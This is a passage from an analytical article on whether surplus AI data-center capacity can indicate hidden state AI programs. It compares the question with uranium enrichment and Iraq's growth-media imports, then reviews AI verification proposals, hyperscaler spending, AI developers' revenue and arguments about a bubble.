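# AI data-center overbuilding and the inference from surplus computing capacity to hidden AI programs

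## How surplus computing capacity came to be read as a sign of hidden purpose

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialized chips that multiply large tables of numbers very quickly. Companies and governments install these chips by the thousand in data centers, buildings that supply racks of computers with electricity, cooling and fast network links. Developers use the chips to train a model, adjusting billions of internal values until it performs well, and operators then use them to run the finished model for customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia, draw about 130 megawatts of power. Builders often commit money to data centers before they have customers to fill them, and some of what they build may exceed demand.

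The same machines serve very different purposes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls AI "dual-use", meaning that it has both civilian and military applications, and for that reason groups it with nuclear, chemical and biological technology. The arithmetic that trains a translation model also trains a model that picks out vehicles in satellite images. A training run that an international agreement prohibits would use the same racks and cables as a permitted one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that to tell them apart, an inspector has to identify the models, data and code that the chips worked on, none of which is visible from outside the building.

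An outside observer therefore sees capacity and has to guess at purpose. One way of guessing starts from quantity. If a country owns far more AI computing capacity than its commercial users could need, perhaps somebody else is using the rest: an army, an intelligence service, or a laboratory training a model that the country has promised not to train. The term *mismatch inference* covers this step from capacity beyond declared civilian need to a probable undeclared purpose. Set out in full, it runs as follows:

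1. Outsiders can measure how much computing capacity a country has.
2. Outsiders can estimate how much of it the country's *declared demand* requires, that is, the commercial and civilian AI use that the state or its companies say the capacity serves. The resulting estimate is the *demand baseline*.
3. Civilian actors do not build far beyond that need.
4. A large surplus over the baseline therefore suggests another purpose.

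Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion that surplus capacity comes from a hidden program is only probable. It loses most of its support if civilian actors do build far beyond need. A company may have surplus capacity without any hidden program because it built on an optimistic forecast or wanted to secure land and power before a competitor did.

### The nuclear model

The model for this reasoning is arms control, especially of uranium enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% U-235, the isotope that fissions in a reactor. Most power reactors need fuel with 3–5% U-235, and weapons need at least 90%. Centrifuges can produce either, so a civilian enrichment plant could also produce uranium for weapons.

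Engineers measure the capacity of a plant in separative work units (SWU), which depend on how much uranium the plant processes, how far it enriches the product and how far it depletes the waste. One kilogram of uranium at 5% takes 7.9 SWU if the waste keeps 0.25% of U-235, and 8.9 SWU if the waste keeps 0.20%. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, the yearly fuel load of a typical 1,000-megawatt light water reactor takes about 140,000 SWU. Macdonald (2021), in *More than We Need*, a study of world enrichment capacity, gives the calculation for any particular reactor:

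yearly SWU = (SWU per unit of heat the fuel yields) × (heat the reactor produces in a year)

Engineering determines both terms on the right. National figures support the benchmark. Macdonald reports that South Korea has slightly more than 23 gigawatts of nuclear power and needs 3.2 million SWU a year, or about 139,000 SWU per gigawatt.

With such a constant, surplus capacity can be calculated by subtraction. For a country with G gigawatts of reactors and an enrichment capacity of C SWU a year, the excess is C − 140,000 × G. This excess can also be converted into a number of weapons. According to a table by Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons-related programs, producing the fuel for five weapons from natural uranium takes about 19,460 SWU, or roughly 3,900 SWU each. A country with a single one-gigawatt reactor and a plant of 200,000 SWU a year would therefore have an excess of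 60,000 SWU, enough for about fifteen weapons annually.

A plant can also arouse suspicion by being too small for its stated purpose. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France disclosed a secret Iranian enrichment plant near Qom, designed for about 3,000 centrifuges. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), officials said this was too few to make commercial sense but "the right size" for a bomb or two a year. President Obama said publicly that the plant's "size and configuration" were inconsistent with a peaceful program (White House, *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility*). The officials had also watched the construction for several years and believed that Iran had meant the site to be secret from the start.

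Even with a physical constant to work from, the parties could not agree on how much enrichment capacity Iran needed. An interim agreement, the Joint Plan of Action, made Iran's "practical needs" the benchmark for its future capacity. One estimate of those needs, summarized by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), was 190,000 SWU a year for Iran's only power reactor, at Bushehr. Iran's total capacity at the time was just over 22,000 SWU, far too little by that estimate. Hibbs (2014), in *Revisiting Enrichment for Bushehr*, dismissed the Iranian claim as not "even remotely" reflecting practical needs, because Russia had undertaken to supply the reactor's fuel and Iran lacked the know-how to fabricate it. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran* likewise says that the Russian supply agreement removed any justification for local enrichment. Physics determined how much enrichment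 the reactor's fuel required but not how much of it Iran had to do itself, so Bushehr's contribution to the baseline could be counted as either 190,000 SWU a year or nothing.

The margin of error also matters, because the World Nuclear Association's rule of thumb and the Iranian estimate differ by some 50,000 SWU a year for reactors of about the same size. At the Iran Watch rate, that difference alone would yield the material for about a dozen weapons.

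Uranium enrichment has also had a speculative boom. Macdonald puts world demand in 2020 at 51.2 million separative work units (SWU), while the capacities he lists for that year add up to about 62 million, a surplus of roughly a fifth over demand. He attributes the surplus to heavy overinvestment in the 1990s and 2000s, which drove the price of enrichment to less than half its long-term average. Stopping and restarting centrifuges is costly, so operators kept them spinning after the Fukushima accident reduced demand, and used the spare capacity to extract more fuel from less uranium. Commercial history accounts for the surplus, even though on paper it equals the separative work needed for more than 2,500 weapons.

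A large new plant in a state without nuclear weapons, such as Saudi Arabia, does alarm Macdonald. He writes in the abstract of his study that such states have no legitimate economic reason to build one. New capacity costs at least $1,000 for each SWU it can produce a year, while an SWU sells for about $50 on the world market. This version of the mismatch inference compares the cost of building with the price of buying, and it works best during a world surplus, when a new plant is harder to explain. But it assumes that investors would not build at a loss on their own account, and Macdonald's history of the 1990s and 2000s shows that they sometimes do.

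### Iraq's growth media

The most instructive case is Iraq's import of complex growth media, the nutrient mixtures in which laboratories grow bacteria. When a United Nations Special Commission inspected Iraq's weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq admitted to a small program of biological research for military purposes but denied having made any weapons. In its report to the Security Council (United Nations, 1995), the Commission examined the growth media imports. Iraq said it had bought the media for hospital diagnostic laboratories, but by its own declarations those hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. In 1988 alone, the state import agency had bought nearly 39,000 kg, enough for some 195 years, although the manufacturer guaranteed the product for only four or five years.

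Iraq had an innocent explanation, a one-time purchasing mistake, and the inspectors tested it. They found that:

- hospitals normally receive media in packages of 0.1 to 1 kg, because an opened package spoils quickly, and these imports came in drums of 25 to 100 kg;
- the agency had bought only a few types, which suited the production of anthrax and botulinum toxin and did not include those that hospitals use most;
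- Iraq had made further purchases in 1989 and 1990, which is hard to square with a single mistake;
- the health ministry had gone on buying small quantities through its own channels all the while.

About 22 tons were still in storage. Iraq claimed that rioters had destroyed the other 17 tons, along with the paperwork, and admitted that documents it had first offered as evidence were "recreated". The Commission concluded that there was a high risk that Iraq had bought the materials to make biological weapons and had used part of them to do so.

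Inspectors were right to infer a hidden biological weapons program from Iraq's excess growth media. A 2004 US Senate report on prewar intelligence, in its section *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, quotes an American intelligence estimate according to which Iraq admitted an offensive program, and 30,000 liters of concentrated agent, only after inspectors confronted it with the excess media. The same estimate listed the nature and amounts of Iraq's stored agent as unresolved. The unaccounted-for media was good evidence that a program had existed, but much weaker evidence about what was left of it.

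The quantity first raised suspicion, because hospital laboratories needed only a small amount of nutrient powder and Iraq's surplus was nearly two hundred times a year's requirement. The product type and packaging were also wrong for the declared purpose, which allowed inspectors to rule out Iraq's claim that the surplus was a mistake.

### What computing lacks

Computing does have a unit comparable to the SWU. Analysts can measure very different chips in arithmetic operations per second, much as engineers measure very different enrichment machines in SWU. A common unit matters because hardware changes. Older gaseous diffusion plants used about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU and modern centrifuges use about 50, but the reactor requires the same number of SWU with either technology. The performance per watt of AI chips improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, according to a figure Scher and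 Thiergart cite.

A gigawatt of light water reactors needs about 140,000 separative work units (SWU) of uranium enrichment a year. Computing has no fixed equivalent for converting declared use into operations. The computing needed to serve a million chatbot users depends on the model's size, the length of its answers, the software's efficiency and how much the operator chooses to spend on quality. The need also has no natural ceiling. A reactor can use only so much fuel, but an AI company can put almost any amount of spare capacity into a larger model and truthfully describe the result as civilian research.

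The inference from surplus capacity to hidden purpose lacks two further supports in AI that it has in uranium enrichment. First, enrichment leaves a physical trace. Uranium at 90% in a plant that declares 5% is suspicious without any estimate of demand, whereas a chip that has finished a prohibited training run looks like any other chip. Second, a weapon requires a fixed amount of separative work, which gives observers a quantity to look for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) warns that the computing needed for dangerous AI capabilities may decrease over time, so a surplus too small to matter under one generation of methods could suffice under the next.

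Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips with uranium, and the comparison holds for their purpose. They treat both as scarce inputs that states can guard, count and keep from terrorist groups and small pariah states. Doing so requires knowing where the chips are, but not how many a country ought to have.

### The inference in writing on AI verification

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) contains the clearest use of the mismatch inference for AI. It reviews ten ways to detect training runs and data centers that an agreement does not authorize. Several need no consent from the suspected state, including the analysis of customs data. According to the paper, a surge in imports of high-performance chips to a region of concern "would indicate non-compliance" if it far exceeded the known requirements of declared facilities there.

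Much depends on whether "requirements" means the number of chips that the declared buildings can physically hold or the number that the declared facilities need for their work. On the first reading, if a country declares halls with room for 50,000 chips and imports 150,000, then 100,000 chips are somewhere else, and an inspector can ask where. A speculative builder can pass this test by declaring its halls, even if they have no customers, and would fail it only by stockpiling chips before the halls were ready. The second reading is the full mismatch inference, which relies on an unknown baseline of demand. On that reading, every company that buys chips ahead of customer demand adds to the evidence against its country.

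Other methods on Wasil and colleagues' list depend on the same kind of comparison. Banks would flag "large or unusual" purchases of AI hardware, which requires some idea of a usual purchase. Analysts would watch electricity use for patterns that suggest large clusters of chips. Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent economists who questioned China's reported growth because it did not match the country's energy consumption. Economic growth has a fairly stable relation to energy consumption, but AI demand does not yet have such a relation to a physical quantity. Wasil and colleagues call none of the methods foolproof and recommend layering several so that each covers the gaps in the others. For customs data they name two evasions, making chips at home and using older ones, both of which defeat the method by hiding capacity. An innocent surplus poses the opposite problem, a false alarm about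 a country that has no hidden program.

Later proposals mostly compare other quantities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would have verifiers collect several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors and cross-check declared clusters against them. This compares chips sold with chips declared and requires no estimate of demand. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking declared uses of large-scale computing and ruling out undeclared ones. To rule out undeclared uses, verifiers would establish that no one has a hidden data center and that the use of every known one is accounted for, which includes checking that the declared work adds up to what the chips could have done. A company with ten times the computing capacity it can sell would pass if it could show what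 its chips had been doing, even if they had been idle.

Koopmanschap and Barten state the principle behind this approach most plainly, writing that wherever enough capacity exists to violate an agreement, that capacity must be under control, regardless of need. Of the eight proposals they compare, seven include a registry of chip locations, while only two, one of them by Wasil and colleagues, include financial intelligence. Tracing chips to their owners is still difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research institute Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million attributed to China and 3.36 million with smaller or unknown owners. Some of those smaller owners are known companies, so Koopmanschap and Barten give only a rough estimate of the number of chips with no known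 owner, from hundreds of thousands to millions. Sales records or an inspection can still identify a missing owner, but inspectors cannot determine a baseline for demand by visiting buildings, because that requires economic knowledge that is missing.

### Three meanings of surplus

In discussions of AI overbuilding, "surplus" refers to three largely unrelated conditions. *Financial surplus* is capacity that costs more than it earns, whether or not it is in use. *Idle surplus* is capacity that is installed but not doing useful work. *Unexplained surplus* is capacity that no declared use accounts for, and only this kind is directly relevant to whether a hidden purpose exists.

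A data center's owner might rent every chip, at half of what it costs to provide, to a company with a popular free chatbot. The site would lose money each month, making it a financial surplus, but its chips would run day and night and the chatbot would explain their use. If a defense ministry secretly rented an identical site next door at full price, that site would be profitable and busy, but no declared use would explain its activity. An investor looking for waste would pick out the first site and overlook the second. Losses or empty racks can therefore be evidence of a secret program only when combined with an account of what the declared users are doing.

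### Speculation as a rival cause and as a confounder

Writers who doubt the mismatch inference may say that speculation "confounds" it. The remedy depends on whether they use the word loosely or strictly.

Surplus computing capacity can come from a speculative building boom as well as from a hidden program, and an observer who sees only the surplus cannot tell which produced it. The more often booms produce surpluses of that size, the less a surplus counts as evidence of a hidden program. The remedy is to estimate how much surplus speculation normally leaves behind, subtract it, and look at what remains.

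A *confounder* in the strict sense is a third factor that drives both of the things an observer is trying to connect. Rivalry between states is the obvious candidate. Hendrycks and colleagues describe nations and corporations as investing heavily in AI to gain a strategic advantage. This rivalry could lead companies to overbuild, because governments press them for capacity and lenders expect the state to back it. It could also lead the same governments to start secret programs. Surpluses and hidden programs would then appear in the same countries although neither had caused the other, and a surplus might even be a good predictor of a program. But the program would not be using the surplus chips, so inspectors who traced them all would find a half-empty commercial data center while the program continued elsewhere.

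Subtracting a normal level of speculation does not solve this problem. The observer would have to compare countries that face similar rivalry but have different surpluses, but very few countries build AI capacity on the largest scale.

A surplus might also lead to a hidden program. Macdonald raises this possibility for enrichment, where a state could use a large civilian organization as cover while it slowly gathered material and expertise for a covert plant. Spare computing capacity would offer a similar opportunity, since a government that wanted a secret training run could take over idle chips without building or importing anything. In that case the building boom itself would have been innocent, and the surplus would look the same just before and after the diversion.

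## Company and state accounts: investment compared with AI revenue

A demand baseline requires a measure of how much AI computing people want, and financial accounts are a natural source. Listed companies publish them every quarter, and customers who pay for a service probably use it. Measuring in dollars also lets an observer add up things as different as chips, buildings and power lines. If companies spend more on AI capacity than customers pay for AI, the gap might serve as an estimate of ordinary speculative excess, which the observer could subtract from a country's surplus computing capacity.

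### What the largest builders spend

The best-documented builders are American *hyperscalers*, companies that run the largest cloud data centers. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips (capital expenditure). That was 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX*, a quarterly tracker of such spending (Fitzgerald 2026). The four companies expect to spend a total of $720–740 billion for the full year, up from a forecast of a little over $640 billion in January.

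The spending has used up most of the cash these businesses generate. Free cash flow, the operating cash left after capital expenditure, was negative at three of the four, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times figures.

| Company | Capital expenditure, third quarter (Fitzgerald) | Guidance for 2026 (Fitzgerald) | Free cash flow, third quarter (Finance.ua) |
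|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Sources disagree even on the figures for a finished quarter. Fitzgerald's number for Amazon includes finance leases, long rentals that accountants treat as purchases. The Financial Times gives $75.8 billion, and Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard* (2026) gives $77.3 billion. The same scorecard puts Amazon's cash burn at $7.6 billion, less than a quarter of the Financial Times figure.

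Capital expenditure also leaves out some of the capacity that a company will control. Meta has committed to pay a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent the facilities starting in 2028 and 2029. Companies also sometimes change their guidance without changing their plans. Microsoft lowered its guidance by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

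The companies have so far described their 2027 spending plans without giving figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks their combined spending is likely to reach $1 trillion. The rating agency Moody's also forecasts more than $1 trillion, up from more than $800 billion in 2026, but for a larger group that includes the software company Oracle and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026) notes that the total would be higher with SpaceX. Finance.ua puts SpaceX's own plan for 2027 at $278 billion.

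Other forecasts differ more than the choice of companies can explain. An article on the website of China's national radio, *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文, 2026), reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs expects hyperscaler spending to grow by 50% to $1.2 trillion, while the London research firm Entext expects growth of about 25%. Starting from the same base, Entext's rate would give $1 trillion. The $200 billion difference is nearly as much as Amazon's budget for 2026.

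### What customers pay

The hyperscalers' cloud divisions are growing quickly. Sales at Amazon Web Services (AWS) rose 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter, Asianet Newsable reports. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). Microsoft's Azure grew 48%.

These figures cover all cloud computing, including the storage and ordinary software hosting that the divisions sold long before the AI boom. Google Cloud's total also includes growing sales of Google's own AI chips, which don't show how the chips are used. Other AI revenue is hard to find because companies earn it through older products. Finance.ua reports that Google does not yet earn as much advertising revenue from AI answers as from traditional search links, but the accounts do not list the two separately.

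AI developers' accounts give a cleaner measure of AI revenue because these companies sell little else. Anthropic filed a prospectus with the American securities regulator in October 2026, before its public share sale. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, fourteen times the figure for the same period of 2025. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion. Anthropic's *run rate*, which converts recent sales into a yearly figure, reached $81 billion at the end of October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Four times the third quarter's revenue is about $68 billion, so estimates of annual demand differ by $13 billion depending on whether they use a recent month or a recent quarter.

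The figures for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, have weaker sourcing. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the company's annual recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion, citing unnamed people familiar with its finances. Later reports do not support that number. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which also relies on an unnamed source, gives a quarterly figure equivalent to $40 billion a year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts the run rate at about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. The company's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections.

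The two developers' latest revenue run rates total about $131 billion a year. This total mixes two ways of accounting for sales made through cloud partners. Anthropic counts the full value of those sales as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026). If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for access to a model and the cloud company keeps $20, the developer reports $100 under the first method and $80 under the second for the same use of the same chips.

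### Commitments and double counting

Suppliers often defend their spending by citing order backlogs, which are future sales already under contract, as evidence of demand. Customers report the same contracts as purchase commitments, and the value of each contract depends on whether the customer can pay.

Anthropic's prospectus lists seven contracts for computing capacity worth $630 billion. Tully reports that 70% of this, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites a New York Times tally of as much as $807 billion over a decade, and adds that some agreements are conditional and may cost less. By November Anthropic had disclosed commitments of $900.9 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). Spread over ten years, that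 is about $90 billion a year, more than the company's run rate in October.

The suppliers may also fail to deliver. SB Energy, a developer majority-owned by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, has contracts for $430 billion in future revenue, mostly from OpenAI. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter essay that draws on the financial press, SB Energy has not yet finished a data center and needs $174 billion in capital. Another builder, Nscale, had about 25,000 of its nearly 500,000 planned advanced chips running in August. Anthropic can abandon a $45 billion contract with Nscale if a large project in West Virginia is late. These contracts reflect customers' forecasts of their own growth and include chips that nobody has installed, so they do not measure current demand or capacity.

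The hyperscalers have made even larger commitments. According to Fitzgerald, Alphabet had $924 billion in purchase commitments at the end of September and another $152 billion in leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Moody's puts the commitments of the five largest American hyperscalers at $2.8 trillion in mid-2026. Moody's measure of their debt, which was $770 billion, excludes most of these commitments.

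Double counting arises in two ways. In the simpler one, a customer's payment passes through several companies, and each records it as revenue. In the first half of 2026 customers paid Anthropic $16.3 billion, and Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, much of it with cloud companies. Those companies bought chips. Nvidia, the largest supplier, had $107.6 billion in data center revenue in its latest quarter, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) attributes $60.1 billion of it to hyperscalers. Those sales are part of the capital expenditure that AI revenue has to justify, so adding them to AI revenue would put the same money on both sides of the comparison.

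In circular financing, a supplier provides the money its customer spends. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, the developer pays that money to a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company uses it to buy the chip maker's products. The cloud company and the chip maker each report $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has bought anything.

Some companies have several roles in AI deals. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Nvidia held $109.7 billion of investments in other companies in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). It is also one of three chip makers supporting Meta's plan to issue $95 billion of securities, Finance.ua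 reports. These ties don't prove that any particular sale was artificial, and Anthropic has thousands of paying business customers. But a demand baseline should count only what final customers pay, because circular sales would inflate it and could conceal a real surplus.

### How chip life changes the required revenue

A company can recover the cost of a data center over the years it uses it, so comparing capital expenditure directly with annual revenue exaggerates the shortfall. Accountants spread the cost over the asset's expected useful life, and each year's share is its *depreciation*. Comparing depreciation with revenue instead requires an assumption about how long a chip remains worth running.

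The midpoint of the four companies' spending guidance for 2026 is $730 billion. If all of it bought chips that lasted three years, the yearly cost would be $730 billion ÷ 3, or about $243 billion. If the chips lasted six years, the yearly cost would be about $122 billion, and the companies would need half as much yearly revenue to cover the same purchases.

This calculation treats buildings as if they wore out as quickly as chips. Alphabet reported that servers and networking equipment, with a useful life of six years, made up about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure. Data centers, with useful lives of seven to forty years, made up the rest. If those proportions held for all four companies, equipment would account for $474 billion of the spending and buildings for $256 billion. Spread over twenty years, the buildings would add only about $13 billion a year.

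Some of the spending is unrelated to AI. Amazon also builds for its shopping and delivery business, and by Fitzgerald's dollar figures, AWS accounted for about 65% of Amazon's capital expenditure in the third quarter. At that rate, about $77 billion of Amazon's $220 billion for the year would fall outside the cloud division. Subtracting that from the total leaves $653 billion, and the same split between equipment and buildings applies to it.

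| Treatment of the $730 billion | Yearly cost if chips last three years | Yearly cost if chips last six years |
|---|---|---|
| All of it buys chips | $243 billion | $122 billion |
| 35% buys buildings that last twenty years | $171 billion | $92 billion |
| The same, without Amazon's spending outside AWS | $153 billion | $82 billion |

The remaining sum still includes ordinary cloud computing, and every further tenth assigned to non-AI work lowers the bottom row by a tenth. The bottom row would rise if the companies spent a larger share on short-lived assets. Microsoft now puts about 75% of its capital expenditure into such assets, up from 50% a year earlier, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*, 2026). With Microsoft's proportions, the bottom row would become $171 billion and $90 billion.

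The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, about $131 billion, lies between the two figures in the bottom row. It would cover the yearly cost of the year's purchases if chips last six years, but not if they last three. The comparison is rough because the hyperscalers receive only part of what the developers earn, but also have AI customers of their own. They must also pay for electricity and staff, and investors expect a profit.

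Engineering does not determine which lifetime is right. Performance per watt improves 1.6-fold a year, so a new chip does roughly seventeen times as much work with the same electricity as one six years older. An owner with limited power would have good reason to replace the old chip early. But while computing is scarce, customers may still pay to use the old chip, which would make it worth keeping.

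Chip life also matters less the longer the spending continues. A company that spent $730 billion every year would record $730 billion a year in depreciation after three years if its chips lasted three years, and after six if they lasted six. A longer life delays the full cost, which is one reason companies can report healthy profits during a building boom while their cash runs out.

凤凰网's *AI算力资本开支估算* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, reaches a far larger requirement by assuming that an industry near its investment peak spends 35% of its revenue on capital. At that ratio, spending $730 billion a year requires about $2.1 trillion in yearly revenue. The $82 billion figure is the yearly cost of one year's purchases, while $2.1 trillion is the yearly revenue an industry would need to afford such purchases every year. Either could be called AI's "required revenue". Because they differ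 by a factor of 25, a demand baseline drawn from this range cannot be used to establish that a surplus is abnormal.

### Arguments about a bubble

In *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the industry will build more data centers than its customers can support, as builders of railroads and internet networks did. He expects prices and investment to collapse, damaging the wider economy. Company executives reply that customers want more computing than the companies can supply.

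The case for a bubble starts with cash flow and debt. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had combined free cash flow of $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and about negative $45 billion a year later. *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026) reports that five large technology companies issued $218 billion in investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026. It also reports a Bank of America forecast that the hyperscalers' spending could exceed their cash by about $163 billion in 2027.

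Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that spreading the investment over 25 years might be more convenient, but that Amazon would miss the opportunity if it waited and could fund its plan. Moody's says most hyperscalers can take on more debt. A single quarter's cash flow is also an erratic measure. Alphabet's, for example, included a European fine and the cost of stocking chips for sale.

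The defense is less convincing for smaller companies. CoreWeave signs data center leases of fifteen years or more and rents the capacity to customers for shorter periods, so it must keep paying for the leases if customers leave. In October, the price of one of its bonds fell so far that it yielded more than 15%, a sign that investors feared default. Parekh also reports that worldwide issuance of AI debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. CoreWeave's chief executive called the market's reaction irrational.

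Comparisons with past investment booms give less guidance than either side suggests. Parekh puts peak investment at 2.2% of American economic output for railroads, 1.1% for internet and telecommunications and 3.6% for AI, which would make AI the largest boom. 凤凰网 puts American railroads at 3–4%, British railways at about 6% and AI at around 2%, and concludes that AI investment could still more than double. They rank AI differently because their estimates differ for both American railroads and AI. Even an exact ratio would not show whether AI investment is excessive, because a technology that earned enough could justify a larger share of output.

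The best evidence in defense of the spending is the present shortage, which MacCarthy accepts. He cites Morgan Stanley, which expects demand for about 56 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2027 but only 51 gigawatts of new supply. For 2028, it expects 86 gigawatts of demand and 68 of new supply. Microsoft spent less than planned because capacity arrived late, and Moody's reports that buyers have reserved almost all the memory for AI systems through 2028.

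A shortage at current prices does not prove that customers would pay the full cost. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Its investors are paying for part of its customers' use, and higher prices would presumably reduce that use. Scarcity also encourages buyers to ask for more than they need. MacCarthy describes "phantom" data centers, where a developer requests power from several utilities at once but intends to build only one data center.

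Rapid revenue growth is harder for critics to dismiss. Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing infrastructure in the last quarter of 2025, and about $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. But its revenue growth then slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and it returned to a small operating loss. OpenAI's stalled run rate suggests that growth can also stop for months. One or two quarters are too short to establish a trend, but the companies have signed decade-long contracts based on such figures.

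Executives also have to consider the risk of falling behind. The Business Times describes investors as worried both that companies will spend too much and that they will lose ground to rivals by spending too little. A company loses money on any excess capacity, but it may lose its place in the market altogether if it builds too little, so building beyond the expected need can be sensible for each company alone. When all of them follow this reasoning, their combined capacity may exceed any demand that could appear. A whole industry could therefore overbuild without anyone having a secret purpose, which contradicts the mismatch inference's premise that civilian actors do not build far beyond need.

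Forecasts for 2028 differ on when the boom will end. According to 文, JPMorgan expects AI spending to level off early that year, while Morgan Stanley expects cloud companies' spending to grow another 12%. Vicky Redwood of the research firm Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall by about 10%, but she expects this to take only 0.1 percentage points off American economic growth, a much milder outcome than MacCarthy fears. Oracle expects its capital expenditure to fall in its 2029 fiscal year, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026).

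Evidence from late 2026 shows a shortage of computing capacity, while the glut is still a prediction. Both could be right, since data centers ordered during a shortage may open after it ends. An observer who measured demand in 2026 would then rule out ordinary overbuilding as an explanation for surplus capacity, but might accept that explanation for the same buildings in 2028, even though their owners and purposes had not changed.

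### State budgets

Revenue is even less useful as a baseline when a government builds the data centers. China's industry ministry has set a target of 9,800 exaflops (EFLOPS, or 10^18 arithmetic operations per second) of AI computing capacity by 2030, more than four times the country's total in June 2026. The Russian technology site ServerNews reports that China intends to spend 3.7 trillion yuan ($532 billion) on information infrastructure over the plan's five years. That averages about $106 billion a year, roughly a seventh of what the four American companies expect to spend in 2026.

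The two amounts are not directly comparable, because information infrastructure is a broader category than AI data centers and Chinese technology companies have their own investment budgets. The Chinese target specifies an amount of computing power but requires no revenue, so local officials and contractors can meet it by installing machines even if no customers pay to use them.

A government may have good reasons to accept a loss. China's plan provides for the use of domestically made AI chips, so building even a half-empty data center could support Chinese chip makers. The plan also continues a policy of moving computing from crowded eastern regions to the west, where land is cheap and energy plentiful. A Gulf state could build a campus to prepare for a future with less oil income, and a European government could pay for computers that its universities use free of charge. In each case the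 accounts would show more spending than revenue, and the declared policy would be enough to explain the gap.

A government could also fund an undeclared AI program from its public budget. 凤凰网 estimates that a gigawatt of AI data center capacity in the United States costs at least $40 billion. At that price, 1% of China's planned $532 billion would pay for a site of about 130 megawatts, enough to power 100,000 H100 chips. Nothing suggests that China has done this, but outsiders could not detect it from the budget, because broad headings such as "information infrastructure" do not show what each site is for.

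### Losses, idle chips and hidden customers

A company's profits or losses do not reliably show whether computing capacity is in use. Anthropic's non-cancellable contracts oblige it to pay for computing that it may not use, so a supplier could earn a steady profit from idle chips. OpenAI, by contrast, loses money serving a very popular product. To tell whether chips are idle, an observer would need records of what they are doing, such as figures for *utilization*, the share of capacity in use.

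Company accounts are also a poor guide to demand in any one country. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure covers their operations around the world, and customers can use a data center from abroad. LaC News24 notes that American export rules prohibit selling the most advanced chips to Chinese companies but do not stop them from using those chips remotely. Payments from Chinese companies can therefore appear as revenue in an American company's accounts, while the chips they use count toward a third country's capacity.

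It is even harder to tell from financial records what the computing is used for, because a supplier records a payment the same way whatever the customer does with the chips. A ministry that secretly rented capacity would even reduce the financial surplus, because its payments would add to the supplier's cloud revenue.

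## Usage reports: busy data centers in the United States, idle ones in China

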